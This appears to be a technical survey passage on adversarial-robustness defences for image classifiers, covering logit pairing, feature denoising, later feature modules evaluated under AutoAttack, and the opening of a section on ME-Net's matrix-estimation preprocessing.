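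Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that the designers had made public. Using the designers' own evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the wrong class that the attack had chosen at random. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. A network with ordinary training also ends up near 0% at this budget, so the released model had no measurable advantage over an undefended one.

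Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why short attacks had missed this. With ALP, the surface was sometimes bumpier, with a dip in the loss close to the image. PGD still got through this region, but it took more steps than on an undefended network. Stopping the attack after ten or twenty steps therefore makes the defence look more robust than it is.

They also objected that ALP's training objective departs from the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. The formula includes only worst-case images in the loss, whereas ALP also minimises the loss on clean images. The designers also made their training examples with a targeted attack, which makes a chosen wrong class more likely instead of making the correct class as unlikely as possible, so the inner step of the formula no longer searches for the worst case. A further objection was that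 the designers had reported results only for targeted attacks, which are easier to resist.

The designers accepted the result in private correspondence but replied that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% did come from a different model, an Inception v3 network, while the released model was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, as the code repository *adversarial logit pairing analysis* records. Engstrom and colleagues therefore did not refute the 27.9% directly, but they removed most of the reason to believe it, because it rested on an attack of just ten steps.

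Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) replied differently in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that the released model was trained with ALP and a classification loss on clean images only, although ALP's designers mainly advocated combining it with half-and-half adversarial training. A fair test had to include that combination, as well as the two methods that take little compute, which Engstrom and colleagues had not tested.

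### Larger steps and thousands of restarts

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with and without each penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. For each dataset, they searched over PGD's step size and number of steps to find settings that made the attack strong. They then ran the attack from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

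On MNIST, the perturbation budget was 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.3 of the full range. The usual attack takes 40 steps of 2.55. Under that attack, clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy and logit squeezing kept 70.6%. With 200 steps of 50, large enough to jump over small bumps in the loss, accuracy fell to 29.1% and 39.0%. With 10,000 restarts, it fell to 4.1% and 5.0%.

So many restarts were necessary because the loss surface around these networks has many local maxima, and PGD climbs to whichever is nearest. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images. On MNIST, a run is certain to have succeeded if its loss reaches −ln(0.1), about 2.3, because the correct class then has a probability of at most 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must be as probable. For some images, only a small share of the runs reached that loss, so an evaluator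 who tried one random start would probably have recorded those images as robust.

SPSA did not expose the problem either, leaving accuracy on MNIST at 44.8% for clean pairing and 54.1% for squeezing. Like PGD, it increases the loss in small steps and gets stuck at the same local maxima. The SPSA column in Summers and Dinneen's results is therefore also weaker evidence of robustness.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, so all the robust accuracies below are low. The weaker attack used 10 steps and one start, and the stronger used 400 steps and 100 starts.

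| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean classification loss + ALP | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial + ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
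| Fully adversarial + ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Under the weaker attack, squeezing has the highest robust accuracy in the table, ahead of every form of adversarial training. Under the stronger attack, its robust accuracy is almost as low as that of ordinary training. Anyone who tested with only ten attack steps would have recommended squeezing, which takes the least compute, over all the methods that work.

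ALP held up better under the stronger attack, adding 3.2 points to half-adversarial training. It added nothing to fully adversarial training, where it had gained 3 points under the weaker attack. On MNIST, ALP raised the accuracy of half-adversarial training from 88.2% to 89.9% but lowered that of fully adversarial training from 88.0% to 85.7%. Under the usual attack, ALP had scored higher in both cases.

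### What 1,000 images can settle

Mosbach and colleagues tested robustness on 1,000 images per dataset, so each image accounts for a tenth of a percentage point. Their code, published by uds-lsv as *evaluating logit pairing methods*, loads the same images for every model, so comparisons between models are paired and have less sampling error than comparisons on separate samples.

The gain of 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 is 32 more images. If the two networks disagree on 10% of the test images, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.2 points. In the worst case, in which no image survives the attack on both networks, it runs from about 0.6 to 5.8. Chance in the choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. The deficit of 0.3 points for fully adversarial training is three images, which is too few to show a difference.

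These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and Mosbach and colleagues give one result for each version. They also trained every network, including the baseline, with Adam, an optimiser that lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points in the comparison by Pang and colleagues. A penalty that helps a poorly optimised network may add less to a well-optimised one.

Summers and Dinneen trained with SGD and momentum and found a gain of about 3 points from ALP with fully adversarial training, where Mosbach and colleagues found none. The experiments also used different networks, and Summers and Dinneen's budget was roughly half as large. They ran a 1,000-step attack on the whole test set, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gain. But the gain nearly vanished under SPSA, so the evidence for ALP on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from PGD attacks. Neither group could use AutoAttack,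 which appeared in 2020.

### Tiny ImageNet and the choice of training attack

On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues trained some networks on targeted examples and others on untargeted ones, so their results also let us check Engstrom and colleagues' complaint about targeted training examples. The targeted training attacks aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. All the robust accuracies in this table are for test attacks with random target classes and a budget of 16/255. As before, the weaker attack used 10 steps, and the stronger used 400 steps and 100 starts.

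| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial, targeted | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial, targeted + ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial, targeted | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Fully adversarial, targeted + ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |
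| Half adversarial, untargeted | 54.7% | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| Half adversarial, untargeted + ALP | 37.4% | 26.1% | 20.1% |
| Fully adversarial, untargeted | 19.6% | 15.4% | 12.5% |

With fully adversarial, targeted training, ALP changes robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two images, and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Even the sign of the robustness difference is uncertain. When Mosbach and colleagues had the test attack target the least likely class instead of a random one, the network without ALP had higher robust accuracy, 21.8% against 19.7%. The random-target results also contain extra noise because the evaluation did not fix the random seed, according to the notes to *evaluating logit pairing methods*, so two networks could face different target classes on the same image.

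ALP does more for half-adversarial training on targeted examples, raising accuracy under attack by 4.1 points. Correcting the base procedure by training on untargeted examples instead raises it by 8.5 points, from 9.4% to 17.9%, about twice the gain from ALP on this dataset. It also raises clean accuracy by 8.4 points. Without ALP, the half-adversarial network trained on untargeted examples beats the fully adversarial network trained on targeted examples with ALP on both measures.

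Adding ALP to the improved baseline raises robust accuracy from 17.9% to 20.1%, a gain of 22 images. This gain is statistically borderline, at a little more than two standard errors if the networks disagree on 10% of the images and about one and a half if they disagree on 20%. Clean accuracy falls by 17.3 points, which few users would accept in exchange for the gain even if it is real.

The results support Engstrom and colleagues less clearly on their other point, about clean images in the loss. Removing those images helped when the training examples were targeted but hurt when they were untargeted. In the untargeted case, clean accuracy fell to 19.6%, which suggests that the network had trouble learning the task. On CIFAR-10, half-adversarial and fully adversarial training without ALP differed by less than a point.

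Mosbach and colleagues also attacked another model released by ALP's developers, which was pretrained on full ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Pretraining gave it 72.0% clean accuracy, far above the rest. Its robust accuracy was 31.8% under the weaker attack, the highest of any model, but fell to 3.6% under the stronger one, below every adversarially trained network in the table.

### Adversarial examples inside the penalty

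In the CIFAR-10 results of Mosbach and colleagues, the network trained with a clean classification loss plus ALP ("Plain + ALP") kept 10.7% accuracy under the stronger attack, more than any network with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST it kept 88.9%. They describe this network as trained on clean samples only, which can easily be misread to mean that ALP produced robustness without adversarial training.

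The description is true only of the classification loss. To compute the pairing term, the trainer still has to run PGD against the current network to make an adversarial version x′ of each image x. Training on this term adjusts the weights to bring f(x′) closer to f(x). If the clean image has its highest logit for "cat" and the adversarial image has nearly the same logits, the network also classifies the adversarial image as "cat". The network therefore learns the correct label for the adversarial image indirectly, through the clean image. This is the case α = 1 in the formula at the start of this section, and it takes about as much computation as any other training with the same PGD attack.

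This indirect route is less dependable than a classification loss on x′. On Tiny ImageNet, the same method kept only 1.4% accuracy with untargeted training examples and 0.8% with targeted ones. One possible reason is that a network can lower the pairing term by shrinking all its logits, and without a classification loss on the adversarial images, nothing else in the objective requires it to classify them correctly.

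The proper ablation also removes adversarial examples from the penalty, which leaves clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. Their accuracy under the stronger attacks was between 0.0% and 5.0% on all three datasets. The true figures may be even lower, since the restarts were still finding new adversarial examples on MNIST.

Later work kept the pairing term and tried to apply it more selectively. In *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020) divided test images into those that an ALP network classified correctly both before and after an attack, and those it classified correctly only before. On CIFAR-10, the average pairing loss was 0.52 for the first group and 2.74 for the second. During training, it fell for the first group and rose for the second. Wu and colleagues argue that the large penalty on the second group got in the way of learning to classify those images.

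Their remedy multiplies each image's pairing loss by the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean image, so an image with a probability of 30% gets only 30% of the full penalty. They combine this with a form of dropout that, at each training step, keeps only the half of the last hidden layer's features that contribute most to the loss. They report better robustness than ALP, but their analysis relies on seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, an even shorter attack than the one that had made logit squeezing look better than adversarial training. They note that TRADES, a more successful loss from 2019, also pulls the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images together.

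## Feature denoising and later feature modules, 2018 to 2026

Logit pairing acts on a network's final outputs, while other refinements act on the layers between the image and the logits. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position. When Xie and colleagues plotted these maps for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, they saw that adversarial images produced activity in regions with nothing relevant. For example, the features for a picture of a digital clock were mostly active on the clock itself. After an attack, they were also active across the background, and the network classified the picture as a space heater.

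The budget ε limits the change to each pixel but not the resulting change in the features, which grows from layer to layer. Xie and colleagues regarded this change as noise and built blocks to filter it out. They conceded that the noise, though easy to see, is hard to measure, because adding a block changes the scale of all the features and makes networks with and without the block difficult to compare. The evidence for the blocks is therefore the accuracy of the networks that contain them.

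### Inside a denoising block

The best version uses non-local means, an older technique for cleaning up photographs. Let xᵢ be the list of channel values at position i in the feature maps. The block first computes a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The function f gives more weight to positions whose features resemble those at i, and C(x) normalises the result. In the "Gaussian" version,

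f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d ),

where θ and φ are learned linear maps and d is the number of channels. C(x) is the sum of f over all j, so the weights add up to 1. This is nearly the self-attention computation in transformers, except that it averages the features themselves instead of a learned transformation of them. A simpler version uses the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ as the weight and divides by the number of positions. It has no learned parameters.

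Suppose a single channel has the value 2 at three positions on the same object, and an attack lowers the third value to 1. If θ and φ leave the values unchanged, the weights for the third position are e², e² and e¹, or about 7.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The weighted average raises the third value from 1 to 1.84, close to its original 2, and lowers the other two only slightly, from 2 to 1.94.

Next, a 1×1 convolution multiplies the averaged channel values at every position by the same learned matrix W. A residual connection then adds the result to the block's original input:

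zᵢ = xᵢ + W · yᵢ

With one channel, W is a single number. If W is 0.5, the three outputs are 2.97, 2.97 and 1.92, so the damaged position has 65% of its neighbours' strength instead of 50%. The block reduces the noise but does not remove it. Averaging can also erase useful detail. The residual connection preserves that detail, and W sets the balance between reducing noise and keeping detail.

Xie and colleagues added one of these blocks after each of ResNet-152's four main stages and trained the whole network adversarially. The blocks use no randomness or rounding, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through them and adapt the perturbation to the filter.

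### Three points on ImageNet

The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, as in the ImageNet experiments on logit pairing. During training, PGD took 30 steps of size 1 towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and the network trained only on the resulting images. Training the ResNet-152 baseline took 52 hours on 128 GPUs. The test attacks also targeted random wrong classes and covered all 50,000 validation images.

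| Network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 with adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | not tested |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | 49.7% | not given |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The paper's abstract compares 55.7% with the 27.9% reported for logit pairing, a lead of 27.8 points. The ResNet-152 baseline, which has no denoising blocks, accounts for 24.6 of those points, and the blocks added the other 3.2. The 24.6 points can't be attributed to any single change because, as Xie and colleagues pointed out, the logit-pairing network had a different architecture and a different implementation of adversarial training. Replacing ResNet-101 with the deeper ResNet-152 gained 2.8 points, nearly as much as adding the blocks.

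The gain from the denoising blocks is much larger than sampling error. If the two networks' results differ on 10% of the 50,000 images, the standard error of the gap is 0.14 points. The gain was slightly larger against a 2,000-step attack, at 3.4 points, and the attack became little stronger between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The paper gives one result for each adversarially trained network, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

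The blocks also raised clean accuracy under adversarial training, from 62.3% to 65.3%, which explains most of the gain in robust accuracy. The rest came from a small rise in the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack. That share, robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, rose from 84% to 85% under ten steps of PGD and from 63% to 65% under 2,000 steps. Robust accuracy still improved, without the loss of clean accuracy that usually accompanied logit pairing.

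### Is it the denoising or the extra layers?

Any added block makes a network larger, so Xie and colleagues trained two controls. One used "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but do no averaging. The other added four standard ResNet-152 blocks. They also tried simpler filters over a 3×3 neighbourhood: a mean filter, a median filter and a bilateral filter, which weights neighbours by similarity.

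Every filter beat the baseline and both controls under attacks of up to 100 steps. The null block has the same number of extra parameters as the mean filter, the median filter and the dot-product version of non-local means, so parameter count does not explain their advantage. The Gaussian version of non-local means performed best, but only slightly better than the dot-product version.

The mean filter's success surprised the researchers. It averages each position with its neighbours whether or not they are similar, so it cannot separate noise from signal. Smoothing of almost any kind seems to have helped in this network. The standard blocks helped less, even though their 3×3 convolutions could in principle learn the same average.

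The rest of the block matters as much as the filter. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% under a ten-step attack, slightly below the baseline with no blocks, and from 45.5% to 36.8% under a 100-step attack. Without the residual connection, the training loss did not decrease. Denoising therefore helped only when the network could learn how to combine the filtered features with the originals.

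### Transfer attacks and the 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues also tested the networks against the five best attacks from the 2017 NIPS competition, which had no access to their models. The perturbation budget was 32, twice that used in training. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five adversarial versions correctly. By this rule, the competition's winning defence scored 0.04%, mainly because two of the five attacks defeated it.

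| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| No added blocks | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four blocks, non-local, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four blocks, non-local, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| A Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Non-local averaging added 2.1 to 2.3 points over the null blocks. The local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null blocks, so they did not keep the advantage they had under white-box attack. Placing a block after every residual block gained 6.4 points over the baseline, but no control placed null blocks in the same positions, so some of that gain may come from the added layers.

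An entry based on this design won the defence track of the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) in 2018. It correctly classified 50.6% of a secret set of ImageNet-like images against all 48 submitted attacks, again at a budget of 32. The runner-up reached 40.8%, and every other team scored under 10%.

The competition compared whole systems, and no entry tested the winner's network without denoising blocks. That network was a different one, ResNeXt-101, with denoising blocks throughout. In the test with five attacks, adversarial training alone had raised accuracy to 43.1%, so adversarial training probably explains most of the gap between the winner and the weaker entries. The winner was also less robust to white-box attacks than the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks. Its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 40.4%, compared with 45.5% for the ResNet-152, although its training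 settings differed slightly.

### The missing test without adversarial training

Xie and colleagues trained networks with denoising blocks on clean images only, but they measured only clean accuracy. The ResNet-152 baseline reached 78.91%, and two repeat runs were within 0.05 points of it. Networks with denoising blocks ranged from 0.12 points below the baseline to 0.17 above it, and the controls with null and standard blocks were just as close. The researchers concluded that the blocks have no obvious advantage on clean images for a network this deep. In the shallower ResNet-50, however, non-local blocks improved clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

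This experiment rules out the explanation that the blocks simply make ResNet-152 a better classifier under any kind of training. It does not show whether the blocks add robustness without adversarial training, because nobody attacked the cleanly trained networks. A large effect seems unlikely, since filtering without the 1×1 convolution did not help even an adversarially trained network.

### Tests by other researchers

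*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used untargeted attacks, whereas the original evaluation of the denoising network used targeted ones. It compared eight ImageNet models on 1,000 images under FGSM, iterative FGSM and its momentum version, and plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget. The denoising network was the most robust of the eight.

They credited PGD training for this result. The comparison can't show whether the denoising blocks added robustness, because it didn't include a matching ResNet-152 with plain PGD training and no blocks. The other seven models were an undefended network, a logit-pairing network, a network trained on adversarial examples from other models, and four defences that transform or randomise the input. The denoising network was also much deeper than most of them. The appendix by Dong and colleagues lists it as a ResNet-152,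 the logit-pairing model as a ResNet-50 and the other six as Inception v3.

The benchmark also included black-box attacks that query the model, and the two randomised defences were the most accurate against these in most cases. Dong and colleagues attribute this to random predictions that mislead the attacker's search, so the result is weak evidence of how the denoising network would perform against a well-informed attacker.

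*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compares feature denoising with a matching baseline under AutoAttack, on a much smaller network. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept 44.57% accuracy with denoising and 44.11% without it. If the two networks disagree on 10% of the 10,000 test images, the gap of 0.46 points is about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to establish a gain. This doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, because the images, the network and the budget all differ. But the clear 3-point gain has been shown only under targeted PGD on ImageNet, by the designers of the denoising blocks.

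### Later modules under AutoAttack

After 2018, several groups designed other modules that plug into an existing network and alter its features. Most report large gains under PGD. Kim and colleagues' paper and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allow a comparison under AutoAttack on the same network, because each introduces a module and retrains earlier ones alongside it.

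Gonçalves and colleagues tested 18 settings, combining three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), two networks (ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10) and three training losses (plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART). MART gives extra weight to misclassified images. In the table, the first two columns of figures give accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The last two compare each module with its own baseline across the 18 settings.

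| Module | Kim and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues | Settings above baseline | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.11% | 44.28% | | |
| Feature denoising | 44.57% | not tested | | |
| Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) | 44.23% | 43.40% | 0 of 18 | −1.25 |
| Channel-wise feature selection (CIFS) | 43.94% | 43.65% | 0 of 18 | −1.11 |
| Feature separation and recalibration (FSR) | 46.41% | 45.92% | 14 of 18 | +0.21 |
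| Evidence-based multi-feature fusion (EMFF) | not tested | 45.84% | 17 of 18 | +1.32 |
| Activation amplification and attenuation (A3) | not tested | 47.28% | 18 of 18 | +2.28 |

The baselines in this table are weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training on the same network, dataset and budget, and Jia and colleagues reached 48.68%. Both figures are higher than any module's in the table. The networks in the table have somewhat higher clean accuracy, about 84% with A3 against 82.5% for Pang and colleagues, so part of the difference is a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

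Training settings alone can change robust accuracy by several points. Kim's and Gonçalves's groups both trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, which leaves time for robust overfitting. If overfitting lowered the baselines, a module could appear to add robustness just by slowing the overfitting. Neither group tested its module on a ResNet-18 baseline near 48.5%, so it is unknown whether the gains on that network would hold at that level. The WideResNet baselines of Gonçalves and colleagues reached 48.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10, and A3 still gained 2.1 to 3.4 points over them, but that network is larger and they trained it on the same schedule.

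### Suppressing channels

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) introduced CAS in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*. They compared the channels that clean and adversarial images activate and found that adversarial images produced larger activations, spread more evenly over the channels. Adversarial training corrected the size but not the even spread. They therefore trained networks to suppress redundant channels, using the weights of a small auxiliary classifier inside the network to judge which channels matter.

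Yan, Zhang and colleagues took up the same idea in *CIFS* (2021). They observed that adversarial training already strengthens channels that support the correct class and weakens those that count against it. For classes on which the network is very robust, such as "automobile", the most active channels usually had the largest weights in the final layer. Their module amplifies this effect, using the gradients of an auxiliary classifier's outputs to estimate each channel's importance.

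In tests by Kim and colleagues, both modules raised accuracy under C&W, one of the usual attacks, but made almost no difference under AutoAttack. CAS raised accuracy under C&W by 6.1 points, from 47.38% to 53.47%, but by only 0.12 points, or 12 images, under AutoAttack. CIFS gained 2.5 points under C&W and lost 0.17 under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues attribute the C&W results to the auxiliary classifiers, which widen the margin between the correct class and its rivals that C&W tries to reduce.

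The retests by Gonçalves and colleagues were even less favourable, with CAS and CIFS both below the baseline in all 18 settings. They used the official code and recommended settings, though tuning the modules for each case might give better results. On this evidence, neither module adds robustness to adversarial training. AutoAttack was not designed for these modules, so an adaptive attack could only lower their figures further.

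### Separation and recalibration

Kim and colleagues argued that suppression throws away useful information, because activations distorted by an attack still contain some evidence about the correct class. Their FSR module is designed to recover this information. A small network assigns a robustness score to every value in the feature maps, and the module converts each score into a mask value m between 0 and 1. Multiplying the features by m gives a "robust" part, and multiplying by 1 − m gives a "non-robust" part. A second small network computes a correction for the non-robust part, and the module adds the corrected part to the robust part.

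Extra loss terms train these networks by requiring an auxiliary classifier to predict the correct class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part. Once the non-robust part has been corrected, the classifier must predict the correct class from it too.

In the designers' tests on ResNet-18, FSR gained 2.30 points under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training, 1.64 with TRADES and 2.28 with MART. When Gonçalves and colleagues repeated these three comparisons, the gains were 1.64, 0.52 and 0.28. Over all 18 settings, the average gain was only 0.21 points, and with WideResNet on CIFAR-100, FSR lost 1.42 points under plain adversarial training and 1.80 under MART. FSR also lowered clean accuracy, from 85.02% to 81.46% in the designers' main comparison.

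The ablations only partly support the explanation for the gain. Without the separation step, so that the second network corrects all the features, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 45.47%, which preserves 1.36 of the 2.30 points gained. Removing the correction and keeping only the robust part gave 44.96%. In the supplementary materials, Kim and colleagues also replaced the learned mask with a random one. Against the strongest of four attacks on each image, this version gained 1.3 points over the baseline, compared with 2.8 for the full module. A large part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the non-robust activations. It may come from the auxiliary losses or from the added layers, which enlarge the network by 11%. The ablations don't include an equally large network with neither the mask nor the auxiliary losses, which would separate these explanations.

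Kim and colleagues took some care to avoid gradient masking. They replaced a hard mask of zeros and ones with a smooth one, and checked that accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and reached zero with an unlimited budget. The smooth mask is nevertheless quite steep. At test time their formula reduces to

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−r/τ)), with τ = 0.1.

A score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.993, and a score of −0.5 gives 0.007. The slope falls from 2.5 at a score of 0 to about 0.0005 at a score of 1. The mask is differentiable, but values with scores far from 0 pass almost no gradient back through it. An attacker could use a larger τ to compute gradients while keeping the original τ for the prediction, as in BPDA. Kim and colleagues did not report an attack of this kind. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, is a weak substitute for an attack aimed at the mask.

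The black-box tests of FSR add little evidence. Under NAttack, which searches for adversarial examples by querying the model, FSR scored 52.65% and the baseline 39.55%, a lead of 13 points. But the baseline scored 44.11% under AutoAttack, which had full access to the network, and a query attack should not lower accuracy so much further. NAttack ran on a sample of 1,000 images, and the sample or different attack settings may explain the discrepancy, so the size of FSR's lead is hard to interpret.

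### Fusion, amplification and attenuation

EMFF, which Wang, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, combines features from several layers and refines the representation using estimates of how uncertain each layer's features are. In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, adding it to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.76 points on CIFAR-100. With MART on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 0.27 points, its only loss in 18 settings. Its gains were more consistent than FSR's, and the group that measured them had a competing module, so it had no reason to overstate them. However, the baselines followed the same training schedule, and the tests included no attack designed for EMFF.

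A3, from June 2026, rescales channels. It uses the average activation of each channel to compute a mask that marks some of the channels. It then adds up the absolute activations over all channels (s₁) and over the marked channels (s₂), and computes

F = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

In attenuation mode, which the network uses for its predictions, the module multiplies the marked channels by 1 − F and the others by F. If the total is 999 and the marked channels contribute 99, F is 4.6/6.9, or about 0.67, so the marked channels keep about a third of their strength and the others about two thirds.

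During training, A3 also computes an amplified version of the features, which multiplies the marked channels by 1 + F and the others by 2 − F. Two extra loss terms use this version as a negative example. A ranking term penalises the network whenever the attenuated features of an adversarial image give a higher classification loss than the amplified features. A contrastive term pulls the logits of the clean and adversarial images together, much as logit pairing does, and pushes them away from the amplified logits.

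A3 improved on its baseline in every setting, by 0.87 to 4.26 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, the gain was 3.00 points for ResNet-18 and 3.44 for WideResNet. EMFF outperformed A3 in two of the six Tiny ImageNet settings. A3's results depend heavily on where the module is placed. Moving it to the first block of WideResNet lowered accuracy to 42.55%, almost 6 points below the baseline. Using it in two blocks of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy to 36.87%.

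The published tables also show signs of errors. For RiFT, a fine-tuning method that adds no layers, all seven CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet are identical under TRADES and MART. Two training methods would almost never agree to the second decimal on seven measures, so one row is probably a copy of the other. This does not directly affect the A3 figures, but it is a reason to want a replication.

In their most informative experiment, Gonçalves and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with A3 and then varied the module's mode only at test time.

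| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, marked channels removed | 48.27% | 46.55% |
| Trained with A3, amplification | 47.81% | 45.92% |
| Trained with A3, attenuation | 57.01% | 47.28% |

With the module switched off, the network keeps 2.44 of the 3.00 points it gained under AutoAttack. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the learned weights, and the rescaling itself adds 0.56 points. The extra loss terms are a likely source of the benefit in the weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 45.41% without the ranking term and to 46.70% without the contrastive term. A3 may work mainly as a change to the training loss. If so, it should be compared with other losses on a well-tuned baseline.

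Attenuation raises accuracy by 8.1 points under 100-step PGD but by only 0.56 points under AutoAttack. This rescaling mostly makes PGD less effective and adds little robustness.

Gonçalves and colleagues ran the standard checks for masked gradients. Accuracy fell with more attack steps and larger perturbation budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the three white-box attacks in AutoAttack. A network can pass these checks and still fail against an attack designed for it. An earlier feature module, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in a layer, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it with an attack designed for the abrupt changes this causes. A simple adaptive attack on A3 would make adversarial examples with the module switched off, where PGD works better, and test them with the module on. The paper reports no such attack, so 47.28% is a looser upper bound on robustness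 than the same figure would be for a network without the module.

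## Matrix estimation: ME-Net and the attack that averaged over its randomness, 2019 to 2020

Feature denoising filters the perturbation inside the network, while other defences try to remove it from the image first. By 2019, most defences that preprocess the image had been defeated by BPDA, an attack that replaces a step without a useful gradient with a smooth one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported an exception, *ME-Net*, which deletes pixels at random and rebuilds the image from those that remain. It kept 40.8% accuracy under BPDA without any adversarial training, and it appeared to make adversarial training more robust as well.

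### Rebuilding a picture from half its pixels

ME-Net treats a picture as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and relies on pictures being repetitive. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. In the matrix

[[1, 2], [2, 4]]

the second row is twice the first. If the 4 is missing but we know that the rank is one, the other three entries determine it, because the second row must still be twice the first. A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several such layers, and its singular values measure how much each layer contributes. Photographs usually need few layers. Yang and colleagues found that for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five singular values capture 90% of the image's energy, out of a possible 32.

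The ME-Net paper argued that an adversarial perturbation has a finer, more local structure than the object in the picture. Deleting pixels at random should break up that structure, and a low-rank reconstruction should then restore the object without the perturbation.

Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the remaining pixels is computationally hard. The main version of ME-Net therefore minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values:

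minimise ‖M̂‖* subject to M̂ᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ for every remaining pixel (i, j).

Here X is the picture with missing pixels and M̂ is the reconstruction. The nuclear norm is a substitute for the rank, and in the small example it gives the wrong answer. Filling the gap with 4 gives singular values of 5 and 0, which sum to 5. Filling it with 1 gives 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so minimising the nuclear norm fills the gap with 1. Theorems guarantee a correct or nearly correct result for larger matrices of low rank, provided enough entries remain. A CIFAR-10 picture with its three colour channels side by side is a 32 by 96 matrix, but its rank is only approximately low.

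Universal singular value thresholding (USVT) is much faster. It fills the missing entries with zeros, computes the singular values once, and discards those below a threshold. In the example, the matrix with a zero in place of the 4 has singular values of about 2.56 and 1.56. If the threshold lies between them, only the layer with the larger singular value remains. The missing entry becomes 0.97, but the known 1 also becomes 1.59 and each known 2 becomes 1.24. If the threshold lies below both values, the matrix doesn't change and the missing entry stays at zero.

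### Masks in training and in prediction

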